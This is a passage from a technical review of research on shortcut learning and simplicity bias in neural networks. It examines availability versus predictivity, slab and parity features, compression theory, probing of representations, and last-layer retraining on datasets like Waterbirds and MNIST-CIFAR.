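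Hermann and colleagues then varied the architecture while fixing the ratio at 64 and the shortcut's predictivity at 0.85, a setting in which the default network was biased. Deeper networks were more biased. In a separate comparison with equally predictive features and a ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh units were more biased than a linear network of the same size. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks were relatively unbiased.

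The paper reports a bias of 0.53 for one trained network, but the effect of that bias depends on the optimal classifier. At a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, the optimal reliance is −0.67, so a bias of 0.53 would raise the network's reliance to −0.14. The network would still use the core feature slightly more than the shortcut, but it would use the shortcut far more than the optimal classifier does. With a straight decision boundary, its accuracy on familiar data would be 90.2%, half a percentage point below the best possible. If the shortcut's class means swapped signs in new data, its accuracy would fall to about 54%, compared with 75% for the optimal classifier.

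Nesting had a similar effect. With both amplitudes set to 0.1, networks preferred a feature that had passed through few random layers to one that had passed through many. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one for amplitude, because the random layers probably destroy some information about the feature's exact value. They multiply their inputs by 100 before applying tanh, which pushes most outputs close to +1 or −1. The optimal classifier in this experiment worked directly from the hidden features, so this loss did not affect it.

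### Objects, birds and smiles

Hermann and colleagues next rendered the hidden features as images. Each 224 × 224 image contained a circle and a square at random positions, and $z_s$ and $z_c$ determined their colours. The square covered 400 pixels, and the circle covered one to five times that area. When both colours were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch was more biased towards the circle when the circle was larger. When the circle was four times the size of the square, the network was biased towards it even when its colour was the less predictive of the two.

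The paper describes this as an amplitude ratio of 4, but by the measure used in the earlier regression examples, a circle with four times the area has only twice the amplitude. In those examples, 900 background pixels and nine beak pixels were equivalent to amplitudes of 10 and 1, so the amplitude ratio was the square root of the area ratio. Image networks may therefore favour a less predictive feature at a ratio much lower than 64, although the two experiments also differ in architecture and optimiser.

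For natural photographs, the researchers used 1,200 training images from Waterbirds, keeping the bird's predictivity at 0.99 and varying the background's. As the background became more predictive, the network's accuracy rose on images where bird and background agreed and fell sharply on those where they conflicted. The optimal classifier was far less sensitive to the change, because a bird with a predictivity of 0.99 gives odds of 99 to 1 and a background with 0.95 gives only 19 to 1. If their errors are independent, the best guess therefore always follows the bird. CelebA portraits gave the same pattern when the task was to predict the label "attractive" and the other feature was whether the person was smiling.

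These results show that networks rely more on the background and the smile than the predictivity of those features justifies, but they don't prove neglect. The optimal classifier is given the type of bird in the picture, whereas a network has to infer it from pixels after training on 1,200 examples. If the network could recognise the bird only 80% of the time, relying on a background that is right 90% of the time would be sensible. The objection is stronger for attractiveness, which is a matter of opinion and hard to read from a face. A fairer baseline would be the best available method trained on the same images.

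Six further manipulations changed the pictures while the nominal predictivity of bird and background stayed fixed:

- enlarging the bird, from 5% to 95% of the picture
- deleting up to eight of the nine cells in a grid over the background
- turning the background grey
- blurring it by removing fine detail
- adding random noise to each pixel
- adding noise with a smooth, cloud-like texture

When bird and background conflicted, networks classified the bird correctly more often after each of these changes. The researchers trained at least 500 models for each type. They found similar effects when they trained only the last layer of a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, though the pretraining reduced the influence of the background. Maps of the image regions that affected the output also shifted from the background to the bird when the bird's size increased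 from 40% to 80%.

Most of these changes remove information from the background as well as making it harder to use. A picture missing eight of its nine background cells may no longer show whether there is water, even though it is still labeled as having a water background. The best predictor would then also rely more on the bird. The vector task avoids this problem because rescaling a noiseless input loses no information, so it remains the stronger evidence that availability matters in its own right.

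### The kernel theorems

Hermann and colleagues also argue from theory that shortcut bias is unavoidable in nonlinear networks. They analyze very wide two-layer networks, whose training the neural tangent kernel describes, and assume that all the examples in a class sit at nearly the same point. If the two features have amplitudes $a_1$ and $a_2$, the classes sit at $(a_1\mu_1, a_2\mu_2)$ and at its mirror image.

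The kernel of a linear network then has a single eigenfunction with a nonzero eigenvalue. For a ReLU network, the researchers replace the true kernel with a simpler one that depends on $(1+\cos\theta)^2$, where θ is the angle between two inputs. This kernel has two such eigenfunctions. One is the same linear function as in the linear network, and the other gives the same value to an input and its mirror image.

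The theory next asks how the prediction changes if one feature becomes more available. It multiplies the amplitude of feature i by $b_i$ in the formula for the learned function, then computes the alignment γ between the old and new predictions, which is 1 if they differ only in scale. The sensitivity to feature i is a derivative of this alignment,

$$\zeta_i = \left.\frac{\partial^m \gamma}{\partial b_i^m}\right|_{b=1},$$

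where m is the lowest order at which the two features differ. For a linear network they never differ. For the approximate ReLU kernel they first differ at m = 9. Writing $s_i = a_i^2\mu_i^2/(a_1^2\mu_1^2+a_2^2\mu_2^2)$ for each feature's share of the squared distance from the origin, the result simplifies to

$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2| = 5670\,(s_1s_2)^4\,(s_1-s_2).$$

The network is therefore more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of amplitude and class mean. Availability wins over predictivity when

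$$\frac{a_s}{a_c} > \frac{\mu_c}{\mu_s}.$$

For a core predictivity of 0.9, the required ratio is 1.24 if the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, 2.4 if it is 0.70, and 5.1 if it is 0.60.

The algebra is correct, but the effect it describes is tiny. If two features have equal shares and one doubles in amplitude, the alignment falls below 1 by about two ten-millionths. With the exact ReLU kernel, the first difference appears at the seventh derivative, with the same sign, and the fall is still only seven millionths. Shrinking the dominant feature alters the prediction more than shrinking the other one does, as the theory suggests, but enlarging the dominant feature alters it less than enlarging the other.

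Assuming almost no spread within each class causes a deeper problem. When each class is nearly a point, both features separate the classes perfectly, so their predictivity is 1 whatever their class means. The means then act as a second set of amplitudes and appear in the theorem only in the products $a_i\mu_i$. The theorem therefore can't show a trade-off between predictivity and availability, because the two are no longer distinct in it. Hermann and colleagues raise the same objection to Pezeshki and colleagues' measure of feature strength. Their simulation with the exact kernel and real samples agreed with the theorem, but it gave each class a standard deviation of 0.01, compared with 1 in the experiments. Lim and colleagues call the assumption of small variance "somewhat risky" for real data, where clusters are widely scattered.

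The result for linear networks also means less than it appears to. In terms of the hidden features, the linear predictor in the theorem is proportional to

$$a_1^2\mu_1 z_1 + a_2^2\mu_2 z_2.$$

With equal means and an amplitude ratio of 64, the stronger feature has 4,096 times the weight of the weaker one. This predictor would have a reliance of almost 1 by the measure used in the experiments. It is unbiased under the theorem only because it has a single eigenfunction, so changing an amplitude rescales the whole prediction and leaves the alignment at 1. This is the same case as the regression example with two copies of the same information, where the strong copy supplied nearly all of the output. The evidence that nonlinearity increases the bias comes from the experiments rather than the theorems.

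### Why linear networks can be slow and unbiased

Linear networks showed little bias in the experiments, even though linear regression learns weak inputs slowly. The two results are compatible because bias depends on the classifier that training has reached, not on how long it took to get there. A linear network that has finished training with squared loss, no penalty and enough examples has almost no bias at any amplitude ratio, because its weights can compensate for amplitude.

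A model can be strongly biased toward the shortcut before it has finished learning the core feature. Suppose a single-layer linear model learns the task with a ratio of 64, a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, a shortcut amplitude of 1 and a learning rate of 0.01. After a few hundred steps, the model classifies almost entirely by the shortcut, which gives a bias of about 1.67. The remaining error in the core feature's weight then takes about 480,000 steps to shrink to 37% of its size. Hermann and colleagues trained their networks for only 5,000 steps. Larger inputs or a higher learning rate would speed this up, but even at the point where training becomes unstable, it would still take about 5,000 steps.

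Hermann and colleagues vary only the ratio of the features' amplitudes, on the grounds that the absolute sizes don't matter. This is true of a linear model trained to convergence, but not of one trained for a fixed number of steps at a fixed learning rate. Their linear networks presumably came close to convergence, perhaps because a hidden layer can reduce the difference in how fast the features are learned. Bombari and Mondelli show that, with a ridge penalty, even a linear model trained to convergence can rely on a spurious feature.

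Lim and colleagues conclude that linear networks do favour shortcuts, which appears to contradict the finding. Both results can be true because they measure how much each feature contributes to the output, without subtracting what an optimal predictor would use. Their formulas also show that the network learns a cluster's direction faster as the cluster's centre moves further from the origin. Beyond a certain distance, however, moving the centre further also reduces the final weight on that direction, because each unit of weight has more effect. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that the kernel's eigenvalues are therefore an imperfect guide to what a network relies on after training.

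The vector experiments don't establish whether the bias in nonlinear networks lasts or would fade with more training. All of them used 100 epochs by default, and a core feature with one sixty-fourth of the shortcut's amplitude might still have been gaining influence when training stopped. Measuring the bias at several points in much longer runs would help settle this.

### Later work on the trade-off

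Hermann and colleagues could set availability in their vector task because they generated the data. For other labelled images, Lim and colleagues estimate it from a feature's alignment with the kernel's top eigenvectors, the measure behind their results on digits, birds and faces. If K is the matrix of kernel values between examples and g is the list of labels that a feature would assign, its availability is

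$$A = \frac{g^{\top}Kg}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert K\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. In a small convolutional network, the parts of the prediction with the largest eigenvalues depended mainly on the background in Waterbirds and on the background or the edges of the face in CelebA. The measure can miss a shortcut when a stronger one dominates the true label.

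*Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) tested how the choice of activation function affects which features a network uses, using images that join a handwritten digit to a small photograph. An ordinary ReLU network relied mostly on the digit, which is the simpler feature. The researchers then learned two new activation functions, one that steered the network towards the digit and one that steered it towards the photograph. Gradient descent therefore does not inevitably produce a preference for the digit. But even with a changed activation function, the network came to rely mainly on simple features after enough training steps.

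A different theory puts ease and reliability on a common scale. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a trained network as if it had chosen the shortest description of its training labels. The description has two parts, the bits needed to specify the model and the bits needed to correct its predictions. If the core model costs $L_c$ bits to specify and the shortcut model costs $L_s$, and they leave $D_c$ and $D_s$ bits of error per example, the core model wins once the number of examples exceeds

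$$N^* = \frac{L_c-L_s}{D_s-D_c}.$$

Suppose each feature gives only a yes-or-no answer. Encoding the errors then takes 0.47 bits per example for the core feature, with predictivity 0.90, and 0.61 bits for the shortcut, with predictivity 0.85. Over the 3,200 examples that Hermann and colleagues used, the core feature saves about 450 bits, so this theory predicts that the shortcut wins if its model's description is more than 450 bits shorter. Marty and colleagues estimate the length of that description from how many examples a network needs to learn the model, so amplitude can affect it even though rescaling a feature adds no complexity in the ordinary sense. The theory predicts a sudden switch from one feature to the other, but in their experiments the networks changed over gradually and used both features near the predicted switch, much as a network with a moderate shortcut bias does.

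## Do complex features suffer the same neglect, and does more data help?

A feature can be large and noise-free but still hard to use, because extracting it takes a complicated function. Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple functions of the input before, or instead of, complicated ones. Researchers had mostly cited it to explain why large networks generalise well. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) showed that it can also make networks ignore features that predict the label perfectly. Later studies have built on the paper's datasets.

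### Slabs and paired images

Shah and colleagues measure a feature's complexity by the fewest straight pieces a decision boundary needs to classify as accurately as the feature allows. Their simplest feature, called linear, is a number between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so a single threshold separates the classes. In a k-slab feature, the classes occupy k alternating bands over the same range, so separating them takes k − 1 thresholds. Since both kinds of feature run from −1 to 1, a difference in range can't explain why a network prefers one over the other.

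Their main synthetic dataset has 50,000 examples with one linear feature and 49 separate 5-slab features, each of which determines the label on its own. After training, the researchers scrambled features across the test examples and scored how well the networks ranked examples of the two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scrambling the linear feature cut the score to about 0.5, while scrambling all 49 slab features left it at 1.00 and barely changed the networks' raw outputs. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. Without the linear feature, the networks reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the slabs.

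Each image in the second dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, has a handwritten digit above a small photograph. One class has a zero above a car, and the other has a one above a truck. Four standard convolutional networks still scored 1.00 when the researchers scrambled the photographs, but scored between 0.50 and 0.54 when they scrambled the digits. The pattern held with other pairs of digits or objects. One of the networks distinguished cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) later found that the top-ranked components of networks trained on the pairs do respond to the photographs.

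In both datasets the simple feature is always right, so this is displacement and not yet neglect in the strict sense.

Shah and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network behaves this way in a reduced version of the task. One input equals the label, a second is 0 for negative examples and either +1 or −1 for positive ones, and the rest are noise. Early in training, each step pushes a hidden unit's weight on the first input by about the same amount. The pushes on its weight for the second input nearly cancel, because +1 and −1 are equally common and pull in opposite directions. They cancel completely when that weight is zero, so a weight that starts small stays small. With d inputs, the weight on the first, simpler input ends up roughly √d times as large as the weight on the second.

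### When the simple feature is less reliable

To test for strict neglect, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature uninformative in 10% of examples, which lowered its predictivity to 0.95, and combined it with 49 perfect 7-slab features. They trained fully connected networks of six sizes on 40,000 examples, choosing the best of 180 combinations of training settings for each size. Test accuracy was between 94.0% and 94.9%, and scrambling the linear feature reduced it to chance. Networks of the same sizes reached almost 100% when trained on the slab features alone, so they could learn a perfect rule but relied on the less accurate linear feature when it was available.

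Training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9%, which is higher than the linear feature alone allows. The networks must have memorised many of the examples that the linear feature could not classify, as the linear model of Puli and colleagues did with a shortcut and noise. Stronger weight decay prevented this, but training and test accuracy then both stayed at 95%, so the networks still did not use the slabs.

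Combining several networks did not help either. When the linear feature had a predictivity of 0.75, ensembles of three, five and ten networks all stayed at 75% accuracy because every member relied on the same feature and made the same mistakes. When all the features were 5-slabs, different networks relied on different features, and an ensemble of ten raised accuracy by about 20 points. Ensembles can therefore combine features of similar complexity, but they don't recover a feature that every member ignores.

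Adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to mislead it, had a similar limit. On data with ten 5-slab and ten 7-slab features, it made networks combine several 5-slabs, but they still ignored the 7-slabs. When the alterations were too large for a network to withstand using the 5-slabs alone, training failed and accuracy fell to 50%. On the paired images, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered inputs from almost zero to over 98%. Shah and colleagues write that these networks still ignored the photographs, but this doesn't fit their figures. They list accuracy with scrambled photographs as about 50%, and a network that ignored the photographs should have lost almost no accuracy.

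Shah and colleagues suggest that simplicity bias makes networks fragile to changes in the data and to adversarial attacks. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, found a more mixed pattern in CLIP, a family of models that match images to text. They varied the bias by smoothing the activation functions or rescaling internal weights, and measured it by comparing a model's sensitivity to coarse and fine detail. Models with a stronger bias tended to be more accurate on changed data but less resistant to adversarial attacks. The best strength of the bias therefore depends on the task, which also motivates work on learned activation functions.

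### Parity

Counting thresholds is a workable measure of complexity for slabs but is difficult for most other features, as Paren points out. Functions of bits give more control over complexity. *Complexity Matters* (2024) paired a parity over ten bits, which fully determined the label, with a parity over four bits that correlated with the label. Paren's experiments use a variant called k-parity, in which only a hidden half of the bits affects the result.

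Suppose there are four bits and the hidden subset is the first and third. The string 1011 has two ones in those positions, so its parity is even. Changing the third bit gives 1001, which has one, so the parity is odd. Changing the second or fourth bit doesn't affect the parity. A network's predictions don't improve until it finds the whole subset. Finding only the first bit doesn't help, because half the strings that start with 1 are even and half are odd. If the subset contains half the bits, there are 6 possible subsets for four bits, 252 for ten and 12,870 for 16. The XOR function that LaBonte and Muthukumar studied is a parity with a hidden subset of two bits.

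Paren sets each feature's predictivity by corrupting a share of the examples so that their parity gives the wrong label. Availability depends on the string's length, not amplitude, since every bit has the same size.

### Five easy features and one perfect one

In the test closest to Shah and colleagues' noisy slabs, each example contains six parity features. Five have a predictivity of 0.6 and use 2, 4 or 6 bits each. The sixth predicts the label perfectly and uses between 2 and 14 bits. Paren calls the five "weak" and the sixth "strong" to describe their predictivity, but this section calls them the easy features and the perfect feature. Without the perfect feature, a predictor can do no better than a majority vote among the five easy features, which is right 68.3% of the time.

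Paren trained a fully connected network and a small transformer on 8,000 examples. Both reached about 99.9% training accuracy but mostly failed to use the perfect feature once it had ten or more bits. When the easy features had only two bits each, the failure began when the perfect feature had 14 bits. As with the slabs, the networks must have memorised examples instead of learning the rule that explained all of them.

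This is neglect compared with the Bayes-optimal predictor, but it is less clear that the easy features caused it, because they also add bits that the network has to search to find the hidden subset. The table shows the number of subsets of the right size on either side of the point where the networks began to fail.

| Bits in each easy feature | Bits in the perfect feature | Bits in total | Possible subsets | Do the networks use the perfect feature? |
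|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 22 | 74,613 | Mostly |
| 2 | 14 | 24 | 346,104 | No |
| 4 | 8 | 28 | 20,475 | Mostly |
| 4 | 10 | 30 | 142,506 | Mostly not |
| 6 | 8 | 38 | 73,815 | Mostly |
| 6 | 10 | 40 | 658,008 | Mostly not |

In all three cases, the networks succeeded with fewer than 75,000 possible subsets and failed with more than 140,000. The extra bits alone might explain the result, although the number of subsets is only a rough measure of difficulty. A direct control would keep the five easy strings but make them uninformative. Paren found that adding one uninformative string to an 8-bit parity usually made little difference, but that test never had more than 4,845 possible subsets.

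More data helped only one of the two architectures. When every training example was new, so that memorising was useless, the fully connected network's accuracy improved in every case, but the transformer often did worse than it had with 8,000 examples.

### More examples can slow training

Paren investigated this difference using a perfect parity feature with no competing features. With 8,000 training examples, both architectures reliably learned features of up to 16 bits. With 80,000 examples and the same number of training steps, the fully connected network's limit rose to 22 bits, while the transformer got worse. The table shows the transformer's percentage accuracy on an 18-bit feature.

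| Training examples | Fixed number of steps (training / test) | Steps in proportion to data (training / test) |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 99.3 / 53.7 | 81.7 / 49.4 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 / 75.7 | 86.7 / 70.5 |
| 24,000 | 59.4 / 54.9 | 79.2 / 61.0 |
| 80,000 | 50.6 / 50.1 | 100 / 100 |

With 2,400 examples and the fixed number of steps, the transformer memorised the training set without finding the rule. With 80,000 examples, it could not fit the training set, because each example appeared only about 32 times instead of 320. Once the number of steps grew with the dataset, 80,000 examples were enough for perfect accuracy. The extra data therefore slowed training but did not make the rule harder to infer.

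Fewer repetitions of each example only partly explain why larger datasets slow learning. On a 22-bit feature, the transformer reached 90.4% training accuracy with 24,000 examples but only 77.1% with 240,000, even though each example appeared equally often and the larger run had ten times as many steps. Test accuracy was still higher with the larger dataset, at 70.2% against 59.7%. Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, report the same kind of speed-up from small datasets on other algorithmic tasks and argue that chance imbalances in a small sample help the layers' weights grow. Paren also tried training on a tenth of an 80,000-example dataset before switching to all of it. Of three schedules, the best switched after 90% of training.

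Transformers lost less accuracy than fully connected networks when a feature became less predictive, but more when it had more bits. Fully connected networks handled long, reliable features better but tended to memorise noise. *Trapped by simplicity* (2026) also found that transformers can learn some functions from noisy bits but not others, and warns that parity can be a misleading guide to how they handle noise.

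These differences may not come from the architectures. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the fully connected network. It also had a lower learning rate and used weight decay and dropout, which the other network did not. Both had only three layers or blocks, and Paren presents the comparison as a study of two small models rather than a test of which architecture is better. The results show that adding data can fail to help when training time is limited, but they don't show that large transformers have the same limits.

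### Model cost and data cost

The compression theory of Marty and colleagues predicts when more data will change which feature a network uses. The number of bits needed to describe a model is fixed, while the number needed to correct its predictions grows with the number of examples.

The theory therefore predicts two changes as a dataset grows. A network should first abandon a simple shortcut for a more predictive core feature. If some still more complex and more predictive cue exists, it should later adopt that one, even if the cue will not hold elsewhere. Here is an example with invented bit costs:

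| Model | Cost of the model | Data cost per example | Total, 1,000 examples | Total, 20,000 examples | Total, 200,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple shortcut | 100 | 0.8 | 900 | 16,100 | 160,100 |
| Core feature | 1,000 | 0.6 | 1,600 | 13,000 | 121,000 |
| Complex, unreliable cue | 10,000 | 0.5 | 10,500 | 20,000 | 110,000 |

The core feature overtakes the shortcut at 900/0.2 = 4,500 examples, and the complex cue overtakes the core feature at 9,000/0.1 = 90,000. Between those sizes, the preferred model is also the one that will hold up when the data change. Growing the dataset past 4,500 examples removes one unreliable feature, but growing it past 90,000 introduces another.

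Marty and colleagues tested both predictions on versions of Colored MNIST. In the first version, the digit always determined the label, and its colour predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. A fully connected network relied on colour when trained on few examples and on the digit when trained on many.

In the second version, the digit predicted the label correctly only 85% of the time. Colour alone was uninformative, because its relation to the label reversed between two equally common environments. Each environment had its own 50 random patterns, one of which appeared in the right-hand column of pixels in each image. A network that memorised all 100 could therefore identify the environment and then infer the label from the colour. Reliance on the digit peaked at intermediate dataset sizes, then fell as the network learned the patterns. Colour and pattern together predict the training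 labels better than the digit does, so this change is not neglect. But the rule would fail in an environment with unfamiliar patterns.

Across many settings, the predicted dataset sizes at which networks switched what they relied on had a correlation of 0.976 with the observed sizes. Making the shortcut less predictive caused the first switch to happen with less data, and adding more patterns to memorise caused the second to happen with more. This is strong evidence for the theory in small fully connected networks, but the close match partly reflects how Marty and colleagues estimated a model's complexity. They trained networks on data in which only one feature was informative and added up the extra loss before the predictions stopped improving. The theory therefore uses measurements of how much data a network needs to learn each feature alone to predict which one it will use when they compete.

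It can also accommodate the noisy slabs. The linear feature there left 10% of labels undetermined, and encoding those labels takes 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits for 40,000 examples. Ignoring the slabs therefore saves bits overall if learning them would take more than 4,000 extra bits, the number a network would use by guessing at random on its first 4,000 examples. If so, the networks should switch to the slabs once they have enough data, but the experiment used only one dataset size.

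The first switch also fits a simpler test by Paren, who paired an 8-bit parity of predictivity 0.85 with another whose length and predictivity varied. With at least 80,000 examples, both architectures used the better feature in every case. However, the transformer needed more steps as the dataset grew. The compression theory doesn't account for training time, only for what a network will learn if training succeeds, so it can't explain why a transformer trained for a fixed number of steps did worse with more data. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining could reduce the data needed, because a pretrained network needs less additional information to describe complex features, but they did not test this.

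### Simple statistics come first

Networks also learn complex features later than simple ones in real images. Ricci, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A Fourier perspective on the learning dynamics of neural networks*, rewrote images as sums of waves. Each wave has an amplitude, which is its strength in that image, and a phase, which determines where its peaks fall. Amplitude here does not mean the scale at which a predictive feature appears. Edges depend mainly on phases, so an image that combines the phases of a bird photograph with the amplitudes of a snake photograph looks like a noisy bird.

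In images whose statistics are the same everywhere, such as textures, the amplitudes determine how pairs of pixels are correlated, and the phases carry the more complicated patterns. Ricci and colleagues trained a two-layer network to distinguish patches of cotton from patches of lace, and tested it on patches whose phases they had swapped between the classes. At first, the network classified original and swapped patches equally well, so it was using only amplitudes. Later it did worse on the swapped patches, which shows that it had begun to use phases too.

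The researchers also proved that phases alone are hard to learn when the inputs vary equally in every direction. For a single neuron with N inputs, the number of examples needed grows roughly as N³, which is about 17 million for a 16 × 16 patch. Natural images are easier because slow waves have much larger amplitudes than fast ones. When the researchers set all the amplitudes to one, networks took considerably longer to start learning. Networks learned sooner when both classes had the same natural amplitudes, even though only the phases distinguished the classes. They saw this with textures and with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet.

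The speed-up connects the two meanings of amplitude. If a wave has a large average Fourier amplitude, the inputs vary strongly along it, so a complex feature that lies along that wave appears at a larger scale. Whitening, which speeds up the learning of low-amplitude features in linear regression, can therefore slow the learning of complex ones. Ricci and colleagues argue that natural amplitudes reduce the number of examples needed from about N³ to little more than N, but they state this as a conjecture because they did not calculate one term in the proof.

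Other studies have found a similar order. *Position* (2026) summarises evidence that image networks first learn differences between the classes' average inputs, then pairwise correlations, then more complicated statistics. Early in training, language models predict words according to their overall frequency, and they soon learn which words tend to follow which. The paper offers the alternative explanation that networks learn common patterns first, and that common patterns in natural data happen to be simple. This cannot be the whole explanation for phases. In the synthetic data of Ricci and colleagues, the altered phase appears in every example of its class and is the only difference between the classes, but a neuron still needs a very large number of examples to find it.

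## Is a neglected feature missing from the network or only unused?

If a network's answers stay the same when researchers scramble the photographs in MNIST-CIFAR, the network may never have learned to distinguish cars from trucks. Or its inner layers may distinguish them while its last layer gives that distinction almost no weight. Retraining the last layer could bring an underweighted feature into use, but if the feature is missing, the rest of the network has to change too.

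### What a probe measures

A layer's activations are the outputs of its units for a given input. A linear probe is a small classifier trained to predict a feature from those activations while the network's weights stay fixed. For a yes-or-no feature, the probe computes $\sigma(v\cdot h + c)$, where h is the vector of activations and v and c are learned. If the probe is accurate on new inputs, the feature can be predicted from a weighted sum of the activations.

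A linear probe can recover a feature from a layer's activations even if the network doesn't use that feature. Suppose a layer has two units, one that follows the background and one that follows the bird, and the last layer gives them weights of 1 and 0. A probe could identify the bird perfectly, but changing the bird would never change the output. Showing that the network uses a feature requires altering it, either in the input or in the activations, and measuring how the output changes.

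A probe can also succeed where the network has learned nothing. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, probed image networks with random weights, using pictures of a large letter built from small copies of another letter. Probes on the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image network, identified either letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% by chance. An untrained network mixes its inputs randomly but keeps much of their information, so the fair baseline for a probe is its accuracy on the same network before training, not chance.

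### Which of two features a network represents

Hermann and Lampinen then made pictures that each had a shape, a texture and a colour, and trained networks to name one of the three. After training, probes decoded that feature more accurately than they did from the untrained network. They decoded the other two less accurately, though still above chance.

When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, probes decoded colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to decode than before training. When shape and texture were the redundant pair, probes decoded shape better than texture. The untrained networks showed the same order, with colour easiest to decode and texture hardest, and so did a ResNet-50. Which features a network favours may therefore be partly predictable before training, although two pairs of features are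 limited evidence for a general rule.

Either feature was sufficient in those tasks, so one simply displaced the other. In another experiment, a five-layer network received 32-bit strings as input. In each string, 16 bits carried a linear feature, and the other 16 carried an XOR-type feature that matched the label 90% of the time. The network preferred the linear feature even when it matched the label only 80% of the time. If the two features' errors are independent, the best predictor would follow the XOR-type feature whenever they disagree. But the network had only 256 training examples, so scarce data may explain part of its preference.

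Probes could read the harder feature reliably only when the network relied on it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Probes could still recover single bits from the harder half about 80% of the time. The network had kept these bits but had not combined them, so in this case the neglected feature was missing.

### Features that take up little of the activations

A network can also compute a feature perfectly but represent it weakly. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) removed the competition between features by giving each its own output. One output gave the value of a single input, and the other gave the parity of four other inputs. The network learned both and made no errors on new data.

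In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variance in the activations each feature explained. This measure predicts the activations from the feature, the reverse of what a probe does. In the layer just before the outputs, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only around 5%. Both outputs were still always right, so the network had not neglected the hard feature.

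The faint representation was also the one the network used. The researchers took the difference between the average activations with the hard feature present and absent, and added or subtracted multiples of it. This flipped the network's answer about the hard feature on every test input without changing its answer about the easy one, except when the change was extremely large. The same procedure worked for the easy feature but required larger changes.

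Part of the gap in variance explained between easy and hard features comes from the order of learning, since training the network on the hard feature first narrowed it. The other cause is that a network can compute a feature like XOR through several different intermediate steps, which spreads its variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and also counted the variance explained by every pattern of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Rarity has a similar effect to difficulty. Features present in 10% of examples explained less variance than equally hard ones present in 50%.

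The bias is common but not universal. ResNets trained on pictures of single objects represented shape more strongly than colour, even though they learned colour first. Fully connected networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which switches off random units during training, slightly favoured the hard feature.

These differences matter when something else learns from the activations. A new last layer takes the activations as its input, so a feature's share of their variance acts like a squared amplitude. Suppose an easy and a hard feature are equally predictive and redundant, the easy one has 50% of the variance and the hard one 5%, and nothing else in the activations matters. The minimum-norm solution from the regression examples then draws 10/11 of its output from the easy feature and 1/11 from the hard one. Lampinen and colleagues observed a bias in this direction when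 they trained new classifiers on the activations. The classifiers relied mostly on the easy feature when both features were highly predictive, but used the two about equally when both were weakly predictive.

The same imbalance can mislead anyone who simplifies a network to understand it. The two directions of greatest variance were enough to preserve the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until at least four directions were kept. In a plot of the top two directions, the network would appear to have learned only the easy task.

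### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) provides the best-known evidence that core features are often present in the network. Its method, deep feature reweighting, trains a network in the usual way, discards the last layer and fits a new one on held-out data in which every combination of label and shortcut is equally common. The new layer is a logistic regression with a penalty that sets many weights to zero, so it is in effect a linear probe for the label, trained on data where the shortcut no longer helps predict it.

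The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after retraining. Averages are weighted by each group's share of the training data. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence contradicts another, and the shortcut is the presence of words such as "never".

| Dataset | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 | 92.9 | 98.1 | 94.2 |
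| CelebA | 46.9 | 88.3 | 95.3 | 91.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 | 74.7 | 82.8 | 82.1 |
| CivilComments | 55.6 | 70.1 | 92.1 | 87.2 |

Retraining only the last layer gave 92.9% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, so the unchanged layers below must already have carried enough information about the bird to reach that accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested ordinary networks, without retraining, on birds against a plain grey background. One network scored 73.8% on the worst group of normal test images and 93.7% on the grey ones. Another, trained with no counterexamples to the link between bird and background, scored 38.4% and 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey scored 95.5% on the grey images, so the misleading backgrounds had only slightly reduced the other networks' ability to recognise birds.

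When the task was reversed so that the networks had to classify the background, they used the bird as a shortcut. Their worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on normal images and 93.1% on backgrounds without birds. These networks therefore rely on either feature when it correlates with the label, so the background is not uniquely easy for them.

However, all the networks in these Waterbirds tests were pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of birds. The networks may have learned the bird features in pretraining and only kept them during later training. To check what networks learn from scratch, Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small ResNet on MNIST-CIFAR, whose images show a zero or one above a car or truck, and on two variants that replace the vehicle with another digit or an item of clothing. The lower half of the image always determined the label.

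When the upper digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a new last layer could classify images by their lower half almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the digit always matched, the new layer still did well if the lower half showed digits or clothing, but not if it showed photographs of cars and trucks. The network learned the photographs when there was a small share of counterexamples, but largely failed to represent them when there were none and the photographs were redundant.

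As a control, the researchers trained networks on the upper digits alone, then fitted a new last layer to the lower halves. Accuracy was 92.5% for digits, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for cars and trucks. Filters learned for zeros and ones evidently work for other simple shapes, so high accuracy on digits or clothing is weak evidence that a network learned them as core features. High accuracy on cars and trucks is much stronger evidence, because those filters work less well on them.

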